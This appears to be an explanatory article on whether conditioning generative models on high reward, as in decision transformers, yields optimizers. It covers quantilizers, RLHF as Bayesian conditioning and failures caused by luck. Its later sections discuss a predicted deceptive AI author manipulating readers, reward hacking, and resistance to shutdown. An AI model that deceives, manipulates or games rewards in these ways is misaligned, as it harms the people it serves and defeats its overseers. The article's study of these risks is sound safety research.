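# Does conditioning a generative model on high reward produce an optimizer?

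## How reward-conditioned prediction works, and why predictors were thought safe

Reward-conditioned prediction gets goal-directed behaviour from a model trained only to predict. Engineers label each action in records of past behaviour with the reward that followed it, and train a model to predict the action from the reward. Then they enter a high reward and carry out the action the model predicts. The resulting behaviour can look just like that of an agent pursuing reward, although training never scored the model on how much reward it obtained. Whether such a system counts as an optimizer matters for AI safety, because some researchers have argued that predictive models are safer than agents.

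A predictive model, also called a generative model, learns to match the distribution of its data. For example, a language model before fine-tuning assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment, given the start of a text. Conditioning means restricting the model's predictions to cases where a given condition is true, usually by including that condition in the prompt. If the prompt opens like a medical journal article, the model predicts the kind of text that follows such openings.

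In reinforcement learning, a system acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to increase the total reward. Some methods estimate how much reward will follow each action, others directly make the policy more likely to choose actions that led to high reward, and many do both. All of them train the system to get more reward, whereas predictive training only teaches a model to be accurate. For example, a model of a clumsy chess player scores well by predicting clumsy moves.

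### Rewards as inputs

Reward-conditioned prediction goes back to a report by Schmidhuber (2019), *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*. Standard reinforcement learning methods predict rewards, whereas upside-down reinforcement learning takes a desired reward and a time horizon as input and outputs actions. Schmidhuber called this input a command, such as "get so much reward within so much time". Training examples are easy to get, because any stretch of past behaviour is a correct demonstration of how to earn the reward it earned. For example, a robot that moves aimlessly for ten seconds and collects 3 points has shown how to collect 3 points in ten seconds. Every pair of time steps gives one example, so by Schmidhuber's count a single trial of 1,000 steps supplies roughly half a million.

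A companion paper by Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a working algorithm. Its central component is a "behaviour function", which takes the current state, a desired return (total reward) and a number of steps, and gives a probability for each action. An action's probability is the share of past stretches of behaviour that began with it, counting only those that started in that state and earned that return in that number of steps.

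In a small enough world, one can fill in the function by counting, as the paper does for a world with four states. From the starting state, action $a_1$ earns 2 points and leads to a second state, where the only action loses 1 point. Action $a_2$ earns 1 point and ends the episode. So the command "2 points in one step" gives $a_1$, "1 point in one step" gives $a_2$, and "1 point in two steps" gives $a_1$ again, since 2 − 1 = 1. The resulting table does not rank these outcomes, so the command determines whether the result is the higher or lower reward.

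Counting fails when no past stretch matches the command, which is nearly always the case in a realistic environment. Srivastava and colleagues so trained a neural network to approximate the table and to generalize to states and commands outside it. After every step of an episode, their program updates the command by subtracting the reward just received from the desired return and reducing the number of remaining steps by one.

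They said explicitly that the method "does not formally maximize expected returns", though in practice it reached high ones. The loss function stayed purely predictive throughout, and the pressure toward reward came from the choice of data and commands. The training store kept only the best episodes so far, and each new round of exploration began with commands for returns between the average of the top episodes and one standard deviation above it.

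### The decision transformer

Two years later, *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu et al., 2021) applied a similar method to the transformer, the network architecture behind GPT and other language models. The setting was offline reinforcement learning, in which the learner trains on a fixed log of past episodes and cannot try out actions itself.

They begin by relabelling the log. For each step $t$ of an episode that lasts $T$ steps, they compute the return-to-go, which is the total reward from that step to the end:

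$$\hat{R}_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'}$$

An episode with rewards 0, 0, 1, 0, 2 thus has returns-to-go 3, 3, 3, 2, 2. The episode then becomes a sequence of return-to-go, state and action, repeated for each step, which a transformer can process much as it processes a sentence.

In training, the network predicts each recorded action from the return-to-go and state at that step and from everything earlier in a window of recent steps. The loss measures only the mismatch between the predicted action and the recorded one. Losing episodes have lower returns-to-go, but they count as much in the loss as winning ones.

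To use the trained network, the operator picks a target return, such as the highest possible score in a game, and enters it with the starting state. The network outputs an action, the environment returns a reward, and the program subtracts that reward from the target. If the target was 90 and the first action earned 4, the next prediction is conditioned on 86. This repeats until the episode ends.

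Chen and colleagues tested this on four Atari games, using 1 per cent of a log of 50 million game steps. The network's scores were comparable to those of Conservative Q-Learning, then a leading conventional method, on three games and far behind on the fourth. Its response to different targets bears more closely on whether it is an optimizer. When they varied the target over a wide range, the network's return rose and fell with it, and on Pong and two simulated running tasks the two matched almost perfectly. Given a low target, the same network plays about as badly as the operator specified.

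### Shortest paths from random walks

The paper's clearest illustration is a toy problem in which a model must find the shortest path to a goal node in a fixed graph of 20 nodes joined by one-way links. The reward is −1 for each step spent away from the goal and 0 at the goal, so the return-to-go is minus the number of steps remaining, and the shortest path has the highest return. The training data consisted of 1,000 random walks of ten steps each, with no expert demonstrations. The trained model still generated paths close to the shortest possible.

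Suppose that one random walk from node A went through B and reached the goal in seven steps, while another went through C and reached it in three. Relabelling attaches −7 to the move toward B and −3 to the move toward C. A model that has learned these associations predicts C when the input is −3. It does not need to compare the routes, because the labels already record which was shorter.

About 16 per cent of the generated paths appeared nowhere in the training data, so the model was not only retrieving lucky walks. It had also joined pieces of different walks, which is called stitching. For example, one walk might go from A to D and then wander off, while another goes quickly from D to the goal. Stitching is still hard for these systems in general, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this difficulty their central limitation.

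To avoid assuming that anyone knew the length of the shortest path in advance, the researchers had the model predict the return-to-go as well as the action, and they multiplied its return probabilities by a factor that favours short paths. For a path of $k$ steps the factor is proportional to $(11-k)^{10}$, which gives a three-step path about 110 times the weight of a six-step path. The model's own probabilities limit the effect, since a return that hardly ever followed from a given node keeps a very low probability. The system therefore has an explicit preference for high reward, but the preference is in this multiplication, outside the network. In the paper's other experiments, the preference comes from the operator's choice of target.

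In one test, conditioning on reward worked about as well as discarding the failed episodes and imitating the rest. The agent had to pick up a key in the first room to succeed at a door in the third, and random play succeeded 3.1 per cent of the time. After training on 10,000 random episodes, the decision transformer succeeded 94.6 per cent of the time, and a model that imitated only the successful episodes succeeded 95.1 per cent of the time. On Atari, where data were scarcer, conditioning on reward had a clearer advantage. In the game Breakout, the decision transformer scored 267.5, on a scale where 100 is a professional player, while imitating the top tenth of the data gave a score of 28.5. Chen and colleagues suggest that the poor episodes helped the network generalize, even though they were unlike the behaviour it was later conditioned to produce.

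These systems are no longer current, but the method is still in use. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail a closely related method used by the robotics company Physical Intelligence. Their robot model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. A separate network estimates how many steps remain until the task succeeds. The researchers use these estimates to compute each action's "advantage", meaning how much better things went after the action than the network had predicted. During training, the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" appears in the input just before the action. When the robot is in operation, this text is set to "Advantage: positive".

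The resulting robots made espresso for 13 hours straight, and on some of the hardest tasks they more than doubled the number of successful completions per hour. Human corrections and repeated rounds of practice contributed to these results, so the condition alone does not explain them. *ALIGN* (2026) builds on this work by training a model to predict the condition label directly. *Optimal Return-to-Go Guided Decision Transformer for Auto-Bidding in Advertisement* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) adapts the decision transformer to bid in advertising auctions, and *C2* (2026) refines the same approach.

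### Why predictors were thought safe

Writers on AI safety in the 2010s mostly imagined advanced AI as one of a few types. An agent pursues a goal without further instruction, a genie carries out an order and waits for the next, and an oracle answers questions. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Janus Simulators*, the pseudonymous writer Janus argued in September 2022 that language models like GPT are none of these, and called them simulators. On this view, the model resembles a set of physical laws that govern how a text unfolds, and the characters in the text are simulacra that develop under those laws. The model can predict a murderer's next line and then the detective's without wanting either character to succeed.

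Janus cited the decision transformer as the best counterexample to the assumption that an imitator can never outdo the people or programs it imitates. Simulator theory therefore allowed that predicted behaviour could be highly optimized, but it attributed the goals to the simulacra, not to the simulator.

The plainest version of the safety argument is in Jozdien's *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* (2022), which builds on Janus's work. Jozdien argues that a sufficiently good language model approximates a distribution over ways the world could be. A prompt describes some property of a world, and the model samples from the worlds that have it, weighted by how likely they are. Conditioning therefore selects outcomes by "likelihood, not optimality". Asking for a lot of paperclips produces someone who buys a lot of them at a store, rather than a paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical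 machine that converts everything within reach into paperclips. If this is right, researchers could condition a model on the existence of a superhuman alignment researcher and read the output without ever building an agent that has preferences.

The paperclip case is persuasive partly because its condition is so loose. Ordinary ways of ending up with many paperclips vastly outnumber exotic ones. In the graph problem, the condition "reach the goal in the fewest possible steps" excludes all but the best routes, so the likeliest route that satisfies it is also optimal. In both cases, the predictor favors the likeliest outcomes that satisfy the condition, but a stricter condition leaves fewer outcomes to choose from. Jozdien's principle doesn't limit how strict the condition can be.

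Jozdien lists several ways in which laboratories might build dangerous systems before anyone could use a predictive model safely. One is to "convert generative models to optimizers", and Jozdien describes decision transformers as "an initial foray into this kind of work". Jozdien also acknowledges that decision transformers make it hard to separate research on language models from research on reinforcement learning, and raises the possibility that generative models and optimizers lie close together in "model space", the space of all the networks that training could produce. If they do, applying reinforcement learning to a powerful language model might directly produce an optimizer.

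This concession is limited, because Jozdien did not think the closeness was "necessarily true", professed no strong opinion, and was discussing further training with reinforcement learning rather than putting a high reward in the prompt. But Jozdien also allows in the post that predictive training itself might produce an optimizer that merely behaves like a predictor, and says that the arguments for thinking the two are far apart are not strong and may well be false.

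Jozdien's post does not explain why a decision transformer should count as a predictor converted into an optimizer. A decision transformer is a predictive model with a condition in its input, so by the post's own reasoning it should rank outcomes by likelihood, as any other predictive model does. Either it is not really an optimizer, or adding a condition is enough to turn a predictor into one. Which is correct depends on how "optimizer" is defined.

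### Three senses of "optimizer"

A system is an *optimizer by output* if its outputs usually score much higher on some measure than its training data. The decision transformer qualifies, at least when given a high target, because it achieved a 94.6 per cent success rate after training on data with a 3.1 per cent success rate. The label applies to the network and the target together, since the same network plays poorly when given a low target.

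An *optimizer by internal search* is a network that internally compares options against an objective and picks the best. Scores cannot establish that a network does this, because the four-state table of Srivastava and colleagues returns the highest-reward action on command without comparing any options. A trained network might be a compressed version of such a table, or it might have learned something closer to planning. The stitched paths are suggestive but weak evidence for planning. Finding out requires examining the network's internal workings.

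An *optimizer with its own goal* keeps pursuing an objective even when its prompt does not ask for it. Jozdien's claim is mainly about this kind of optimizer, since the supposed advantage of predictive models is that they have no preferences. Evidence from 2021 suggests that the predictors tested had no such goal. A network with a fixed drive toward high scores should have kept scoring well when Chen and colleagues lowered the target, but on the tasks where target and result matched closely, scores fell. However, those were small networks, each trained on a single game or task, and the safety argument is about far more capable models.

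## How strongly a reward condition selects among outcomes

Take an ideal predictor, whose probabilities match its data exactly, and an operator who only asks for rewards that occur in the data. The effect of a reward condition then follows from the definition of conditional probability. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of an outcome $x$, $R(x)$ its reward, and $r$ the target:

$$p(x \mid R \ge r) = \frac{p(x)\,\mathbf{1}[R(x) \ge r]}{P(R \ge r)}$$

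The term $\mathbf{1}[R(x) \ge r]$ is 1 if an outcome reaches the target and 0 otherwise, and $P(R \ge r)$ is the probability that an outcome reaches it. Conditioning removes every outcome below the target and multiplies the probability of each remaining outcome by the same number, $1/P(R \ge r)$. If one episode in ten reaches the target, conditioning can make an outcome at most ten times as likely as before.

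All the remaining outcomes get the same multiplier, so the odds between them do not change, and exceeding the target brings no advantage. Jozdien's principle that conditioning selects by likelihood is therefore correct for outcomes that reach the target.

Suppose a dataset records what people do when they want paperclips. In 90% of episodes they buy 100 at a store, in 9.99% they order 10,000 from a wholesaler, and in 0.01% they seize a factory by fraud and get 1,000,000.

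| Target | Episodes that reach it | Multiplier | Probability of fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 100 | 100% | 1 | 0.01% |
| At least 10,000 | 10% | 10 | 0.1% |
| At least 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 10,000 | 100% |

With a target of 10,000, fraud is still rare because honest orders outnumber it 999 to 1. But no honest order reaches 1,000,000, so with that target a predictor predicts fraud every time, even if it has no preference for paperclips. Fraud's low probability protects the operator only while there are ordinary ways to reach the target, and the operator can't tell from the number 1,000,000 alone that there are none.

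A decision transformer takes an exact return as its input, not a minimum, so the same formula applies with $R = r$ in place of $R \ge r$. Asking for exactly 10,000 paperclips rules out fraud, because fraud produces more than that, but asking for exactly 1,000,000 still guarantees fraud.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed this kind of selection for AI safety in a 2016 paper, as a safer alternative to always taking the highest-scoring action. Her proposed system, called a quantilizer, starts from a base distribution of actions, such as the things people ordinarily do, and ranks them by score. It then samples from the best-scoring fraction $q$, so that common actions within that fraction remain more likely than rare ones. With $q = 1$ it imitates the base distribution, and as $q$ approaches 0 it tends toward choosing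 the best action in the distribution.

Conditioning on a reward of at least $r$ gives a quantilizer with $q = P(R \ge r)$, so no action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as under the base distribution. This bound also limits the expected harm that the score fails to measure. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, sampling from the top 10 per cent causes at most 10 times the expected harm of sampling from the base distribution, and sampling from the top 1 per cent at most 100 times.

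The designer of a quantilizer picks $q$ and so knows the bound in advance, whereas the operator of a reward-conditioned model picks $r$, and the data then determine $q$. In the paperclip example, raising the target from 10,000 to 1,000,000 cuts $q$ from 0.1 to 0.0001, and no target gives a value in between.

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) see this control over the target as an advantage of decision transformers over ordinary reinforcement learning. A careful operator could request as much capability as the model has and no more, which they describe as effectively using the decision transformer as a quantilizer. They add that a careless operator could just as easily request a reward far above any in the data.

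Adam Jermyn, who co-wrote that paper, is more sceptical in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*. Jermyn agrees that a suitably conditioned generative model is a natural way to build a quantilizer, but argues that the quantilizer becomes more powerful only to the extent that it becomes more dangerous. One sample from a model of good people is about as safe and capable as a good person. It is very unlikely to describe a plan for taking over the world or solve a hard problem in quantum chemistry, because both are rare in the base distribution. Taking the best of many samples makes both more likely. The model might produce a brilliant biologist on the best day of their life, or a deceptive AI pretending to be one.

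The paperclip example fits this argument, but it also suggests that the trade-off worsens as selection gets stronger. Sampling from the top 10 per cent raises honest orders from 9.99 to 99.9 per cent and fraud from 0.01 to 0.1 per cent. Both rise tenfold, which many people would accept. Sampling from the top 1 per cent raises fraud to 1 per cent and lowers honest orders to 99 per cent. Honest orders were already near 100 per cent, so the extra selection only added harm. Quantilizing is therefore a good trade-off only when the desired behaviour is fairly common in the data. The superhuman alignment researcher whom Jozdien hoped to simulate would be very rare, if the data contained one at all.

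One commenter on Jermyn's post replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that aren't generative models, not safer than the generative model they start from. Small experiments support both sides. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gave learners a flawed score on three simulated tasks and measured how well they did what the designer wanted. In a pinball game, for instance, a reinforcement learner could run up points by trapping the ball between two bumpers. On the designer's measure, the quantilizers beat the reinforcement learners in all three tasks, but they clearly beat plain imitation in only one and did somewhat worse in the other two.

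Carey shows that the guarantee holds when there is a limit on how far the score can underrate an action. Without that limit, common actions can have large benefits that the score misses, and these can offset a rare disaster in the base distribution's average. The average then looks harmless, even though the top-scoring fraction may consist mostly of the disaster.

Repeated choices weaken the bound further. If a system quantilizes each of six choices in a row with $q = 0.1$, a particular sequence of actions can become up to a million times as likely as it was without quantilizing. Conditioning on the return of the whole episode applies the multiplier $1/P(R \ge r)$ only once, at least where the actions fully determine what happens next.

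### Weighting outcomes by reward

A cutoff treats all outcomes above the target alike. A gradual version gives each outcome more weight the higher its reward:

$$p^*(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{R(x)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Here $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and $\beta$ sets how strong the selection is. A large $\beta$ leaves the distribution almost unchanged, and a small one concentrates it on the outcomes with the highest rewards.

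This formula also describes the goal of a common method for fine-tuning language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict which of two texts people prefer, and then train the language model to produce texts that the reward model scores highly. They usually subtract a KL penalty, which grows as the model's distribution $\pi$ moves away from its original distribution $p$. The model is then supposed to maximize

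$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R(x)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi(x)}{p(x)}\right]$$

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the best possible $\pi$ is exactly $p^*$. The proof takes two steps. Taking logarithms in the definition of $p^*$ and rearranging gives

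$$R(x) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(x)}{p(x)} + \beta \log Z$$

Substituting this into $J$ makes the terms in $p(x)$ cancel, which leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p^*)$$

Only the last term depends on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $J$ is highest when $\pi = p^*$. This result was already known in control theory, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) extends the proof to whole sequences of states and actions.

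Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, with the original model as the prior and the reward as evidence. Without the penalty, the optimal model would put all its probability on the highest-scoring text, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Hubinger and colleagues describe that case as an infinite update.

In the ideal case, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is the same operation as conditioning a predictor, and $\beta$ determines where the result falls between imitation and maximization. If "optimizer" means optimizer by output, there is no sharp line between the two. Whether real fine-tuned models come close to $p^*$ is an empirical question.

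If the reward is 1 for reaching the target and 0 otherwise, the gradual condition approaches the hard one as $\beta$ approaches zero, which gives the formula at the start of this section. Korbak and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that must never swear. The ideal distribution gives texts with swear words zero probability and keeps the relative probabilities of all other texts. One can sample from it by generating texts until one contains no swear words.

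A gradual condition is not always gentler. Suppose the reward is the number of paperclips. When $\beta$ is 1,000,000, the model still buys 100 at the store about 90 per cent of the time, but when $\beta$ falls to 100,000, it commits fraud about 69 per cent of the time. The model never orders from the wholesaler much more than 10 per cent of the time at any value of $\beta$, because fraud earns 100 times the reward and becomes the most likely outcome before ordering becomes common.

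Capping the reward at 10,000 fixes this. Honest orders and fraud then receive the same reward, so honest orders outnumber fraud 999 to 1 however small $\beta$ becomes. Hubinger and colleagues recommend bounded rewards partly because they limit how far the model can move from its original distribution. Where possible, they prefer to ask people how probable it is that an output has the desired property and use the logarithm of the answer as the reward. With $\beta = 1$, the exponential cancels the logarithm, and the result is ordinary conditioning on the property.

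Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, used a similar weighting to choose target returns automatically. They trained a single network on records of 41 Atari games, by players ranging from beginner to expert. At each step the network predicts a distribution over returns, and the program samples a target from it with weight

$$P(R)\,\exp\!\left(\kappa\,\frac{R - R_{\text{low}}}{R_{\text{high}} - R_{\text{low}}}\right), \qquad \kappa = 10$$

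The weighting favours the highest return over the lowest by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so a return to which the network assigns an extremely low probability remains unlikely. Lee and colleagues call the resulting targets "high-but-plausible". Their system averaged 126 per cent of human performance, compared with 101 per cent for its training data. As in the graph experiment, the explicit preference for reward was outside the network. A fixed exponential does not suit every game, and *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer* (2025) estimates the weighting from each game's data.

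### When high rewards come from luck

In all of these examples, the action alone determines the reward. When chance also affects the reward, conditioning on a high reward can lead to worse actions than choosing actions at random from the data.

Suppose that a safe action always gives a reward of 6, while a bet gives 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. The data contain both equally often. Only bets give 10, so a predictor conditioned on a reward of 10 always bets, and its average reward is 1. Copying the data would average 3.5, and a maximizer would take the safe action and get 6. The predictor is right that a reward of 10 implies a bet, so more data would not change its choice. If it were instead conditioned on a reward of at least 6, it would take the safe action 91 per cent of the time and average about 5.5.

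The gradual version can fail in the same way. With $\beta = 1$, weighting each recorded outcome by $e^{R}$ gives the bet a probability of about 85 per cent. Reinforcement learning with the same KL penalty uses average rewards, which are 6 for the safe action and 1 for the bet, and takes the safe action 99 per cent of the time. The two methods are therefore equivalent only if the model's output alone determines the reward, as when a reward model scores a finished text.

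Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, showed this problem in a trained decision transformer. In their simplest task, one action always gives a reward of 1, and two others are gambles with a negative average reward. The decision transformer's best average was −0.02, while Conservative Q-Learning, which estimates the value of each action, found the safe action and scored 1.0. They also proved that, with unlimited data, a reward-conditioned model reliably reaches a target only if knowing that an episode reached it reveals nothing extra about how the environment responded to the actions. A target of 10 in the betting example fails this test because reaching it reveals that the bet won.

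Their remedy is to relabel the data. They train a network to group episodes by behaviour and use a second network to check that the groups carry no information about luck. They then label each episode with its group's average return. In the betting example, every bet would be labelled 1 and every safe action 6, so the highest available target would select the safe action. Relabelling raised the best score on the puzzle game 2048 from 0.57 to 0.81, out of a maximum of 1.

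Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out how much luck a reward condition can tolerate. They assume that the data contain the target return, that the environment is nearly deterministic, and that the program lowers the target by each reward received, as the decision transformer does. The average return then falls short of the target by at most

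$$\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

where $\epsilon$ is the chance that a step turns out differently from usual, $\alpha$ is the share of episodes that reach the target, and $H$ is the number of steps. With no randomness ($\epsilon = 0$) the shortfall is zero, so the right target gives the best possible policy. The factor $1/\alpha$ is the multiplier from the conditioning formula again. A stricter condition magnifies the effect of luck just as it magnifies the probability of rare outcomes.

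Choosing a better target does not always help. Suppose people take a good action 10 per cent of the time and win with it 90 per cent of the time, and otherwise take a bad action that wins 10 per cent of the time. Both actions then produce equally many wins, so a predictor conditioned on winning takes the bad action half the time. Even without randomness, there may be too little data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example in which the number of episodes needed grows as $10^{H/2}$, where $H$ is the number of steps per episode, or about 10 billion episodes for 20 steps. Methods that estimate the value of individual actions avoid this because they can stitch together parts of different episodes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still lists the need for near-determinism and expert data among the fundamental limitations of reward conditioning.

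*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) shows that when each episode either succeeds or fails, imitating the actions from successful episodes never lowers the probability of success. Rather than maximizing average reward, this imitation exactly solves the problem of making the largest first-order improvement in the success rate while keeping the action probabilities within a certain distance of the data. The distance measure heavily penalizes actions that were rare in the data, and the distance allowed depends on how much the choice of action affects success.

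This explains why, in the bet, if success means earning 10, conditioning doubles the probability of success from 5 to 10 per cent but lowers average reward from 3.5 to 1. The predictor optimized the chance of earning 10 rather than the average reward. Russo warns of this risk when people turn a graded reward into a pass mark.

Russo's result also shows how weak the optimization can be. Suppose two slot machines pay out 49.5 and 50.5 per cent of the time, and the data contain equal numbers of plays on each. A win is weak evidence of which machine was played, so conditioning on a win raises the success rate only from 50 to 50.005 per cent, a hundredth of the possible gain. But this is the effect of a single round, and *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) proves that repeated rounds converge on the best policy that uses only actions the initial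 policy sometimes took.

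## Targets above the data, and models trained on their own successes

The conditioning formula is undefined when no episode in the data reaches the target, because $P(R \ge r)$ is then zero and the formula divides zero by zero. A trained network still outputs an action, but the training objective does not constrain which one, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) reports that operators generally set the first target above the highest theoretically possible return, to push the network toward its best behaviour.

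Hubinger and colleagues consider decision transformers more dangerous than ordinary reinforcement learning when used carelessly, because such requests are so easy to make. They advise listing conditions in order of decreasing likelihood, measuring how well the model performs under each, and stopping when performance stops improving. With a decision transformer, this means raising the target step by step. Raising it further after performance has stopped improving adds risk without adding capability.

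### How closely results follow targets

Controlling a model this way works only if its results follow its targets. They did so closely in several of Chen and colleagues' original tests, but less closely in later ones. In *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, Yang and Zhang (2026) tested decision transformers on nine datasets from three simulated walking and running robots. They varied the target from the lowest return to the highest and ran 30 episodes at each setting. The typical gap between target and result was 21 points, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and an expert scores 100. With a running robot called HalfCheetah, the network behaved almost the same whatever return they requested.

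The decision transformer probably ignored low targets because it was imitating the typical episode, rather than pursuing reward regardless of the target. Given a high target and mediocre HalfCheetah data, it scored only 43, while two variants called QT and QCS scored 51 and 59 on the same data.

QT and QCS are better candidates for having a fixed drive toward reward, because their training also pushes the network toward actions that a separate value network rates highly. They scored better than the decision transformer overall but missed their targets by more (34 and 33 points on average), because they tended toward high returns even when the target was low.

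Yang and Zhang's method adds a penalty whenever a higher target leads the network to an action with a lower estimated value. This cut the average gap to 9 points. They also prove that, if the data cover all possible actions, a network trained this way approaches a pure maximizer of estimated value as the target grows without limit. This result depends on the value network, and a plain decision transformer has no such guarantee.

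Testing the effect of a target without running the system is even harder. *Auditing Return Conditioning as a Control Knob* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, points out that changing only the current target in a logged episode mixes the new target with earlier returns-to-go that were known only in hindsight.

### When the best explanation is an AI author

A network that plays Atari will probably just play badly if its target is too high. Hubinger and colleagues consider much broader predictors, which model the world that produced their data, including who wrote what. When such a model is conditioned on an extraordinary output, it has to infer how that output could have come about.

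Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with chess. An exceptionally strong game most likely came from two exceptional human players in 1990, but almost certainly from a computer by 2022. A model conditioned on such a game would therefore predict human play in the first case and machine play in the second. They also had GPT-3.5 continue an article about the future of AI, and the model ended the article by attributing it to "an AI writer". They caution that the model's fine-tuning may have biased it toward that answer.

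An AI author is not necessarily dangerous, since a predicted chess engine just plays good chess. The risk is greater if an operator asks for a complete solution to the alignment problem (how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend) dated one year from now. Humans are very unlikely to produce one that soon, but a deceptive AI might publish something that looks like one to manipulate its readers. The model would then be writing its best guess at that manipulation. This could happen even if the training data contains no such AI, as long as the model assigns some probability to one existing.

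Let $a$ be the probability the model gives to a hidden malign AI, $f$ the probability that such an AI would produce the requested output, and $h$ the probability that humans would. Ignoring other explanations,

$$P(\text{AI} \mid \text{output}) = \frac{af}{af + h}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that $a$ is 1 in 1,000, $h$ is 1 in 100,000, and the AI would certainly produce the output, so $f = 1$. The AI explanation is then 100 times as likely as the human one. The request alone raises the model's probability that such an AI exists from 0.1 per cent to about 99 per cent.

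The assumption that $f = 1$ matters a great deal. Hubinger and colleagues defend it by arguing that a superintelligent AI that knew what operators would ask for could probably arrange the world to match. They add that if $f$ is lower, the danger begins only at less likely requests. The table shows how much lower $f$ would have to be to avoid the danger, both for the same request and for a modest one that humans would fulfil 1 time in 100.

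| Chance that the AI would produce the output ($f$) | Ambitious request ($h$ = 1 in 100,000) | Modest request ($h$ = 1 in 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99% | 9% |
| 10% | 91% | 1% |
| 1% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 0.01% |

There are good reasons to put $f$ well below 1. The AI would have to foresee the request and care about influencing whoever made it. An AI that wanted to stay hidden would also have a reason not to publish a result that no human could have found. But it is easy to publish a document and to foresee a request for a solution to alignment. Even if $f$ is 1 per cent, the ambitious request is as likely to produce the AI's text as a human's.

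The output could also come from a well-meaning AI, or be fiction or a hoax, and these explanations would take some of the probability. Hubinger and colleagues expect fiction to be manageable, because operators can add conditions such as news coverage and endorsements from known researchers. But each added condition makes the full set less likely, and a capable AI could fake the coverage and endorsements too.

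The 99 per cent figure therefore depends on its inputs, and operators may not know what probability their model assigns to a hidden AI. The direction of the effect depends less on them. As requests become more ambitious, $h$ falls toward zero, so the AI explanation eventually becomes the more likely one unless $f$ falls just as fast. This supports the advice to stop early when raising the target. It also limits what conditioning can safely achieve, since Hubinger and colleagues think that asking for something no conceivable human society could produce would essentially guarantee that the model predicts an AI author.

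### Adding the model's own episodes to the data

Engineers can also improve the data instead of setting targets above the returns it contains. The online decision transformer, which Zheng, Zhang and Grover introduced in 2022, first trains on a fixed log like an ordinary decision transformer. Then it acts in its environment with a high target, stores the resulting episodes with their actual returns, and trains on them. As better episodes accumulate, targets that were once too high fall within the range of the data. Srivastava and colleagues had used a similar loop in 2019.

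The improvement depends on the environment. Korbak, commenting on a post about this method, noted that a model that made up whole episodes, rewards included, and then trained on them should not change on average. If $\pi(x)$ is the probability it gives to episode $x$, the average training update is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}[\nabla \log \pi(x)] = \sum_x \nabla \pi(x) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

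The real environment breaks this balance by returning rewards and consequences that the model did not choose.

The post was *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* (Marks, 2022), which distinguishes three ways to set the target:

- A fixed target, such as 100 points, gives something like a satisficer, a system that aims for a result that is good enough.
- A target at a percentile of past rewards, such as the 95th, gives a quantilizer whose standard rises as its results improve. Marks favours this version.
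- Weighting outcomes by the exponential of their reward gives something much closer to an optimizer, and Marks is more nervous about its safety.

Marks argues for the method by comparing two ways of making a picture of a cat. Adjusting an image to maximize a classifier's confidence that it shows a cat produces a jumble of whiskers, ears and fur, while asking a generative model for a cat produces a normal picture. Marks hopes that agents built from generative models will likewise earn high rewards in normal-looking ways. If nobody in the human data knocks over a vase, the model is unlikely to do so, even if the reward doesn't depend on the vase. Reward hacking (scoring highly without doing the intended task), deception and resistance to being turned off should be rare for the same reason.

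Training on the model's own episodes weakens these advantages, since the purpose of such training is to find new behaviour. Marks argues that they should erode slowly, because the model explores by varying what people do, and a new strategy has to become common in the stored episodes before the model treats it as normal. People would therefore have time to notice deception and give it negative feedback. Marks is tentative about this argument and limits it to tasks where people can demonstrate safe behaviour, even if they do the task badly. Hubinger and colleagues are warier of training a model on its own outputs, partly because this makes the model more likely to predict AIs instead of humans.

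### How fast a reward hack spreads

One commenter disputed the claim that new behaviour spreads slowly. The commenter argued that a capable model learns how its environment works, so a single discovery could change its strategy at once, just as a rodent that finds the food in a maze has moved may go straight to the new place next time.

Marks replied with an example. A model has a memory of 10,000 episodes, is conditioned on rewards in the top 5 per cent, and by chance finds one hack that earns more than any other episode. The top 5 per cent is 500 episodes, and 499 of them contain no hack. A model that always hacked would predict those 499 very badly, so training should raise the probability of hacking only slightly.

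The commenter answered that one reward of 10,000 among scores near 100 would change the model's estimate of a top-5-per-cent reward, and it would aim for the hack from then on. Marks responded that the program computes the target from the stored episodes, where one outlier hardly moves the 95th percentile. Marks thought the commenter was picturing a model that tries to obtain a given reward, whereas an online decision transformer imitates its behaviour in past episodes that earned that reward.

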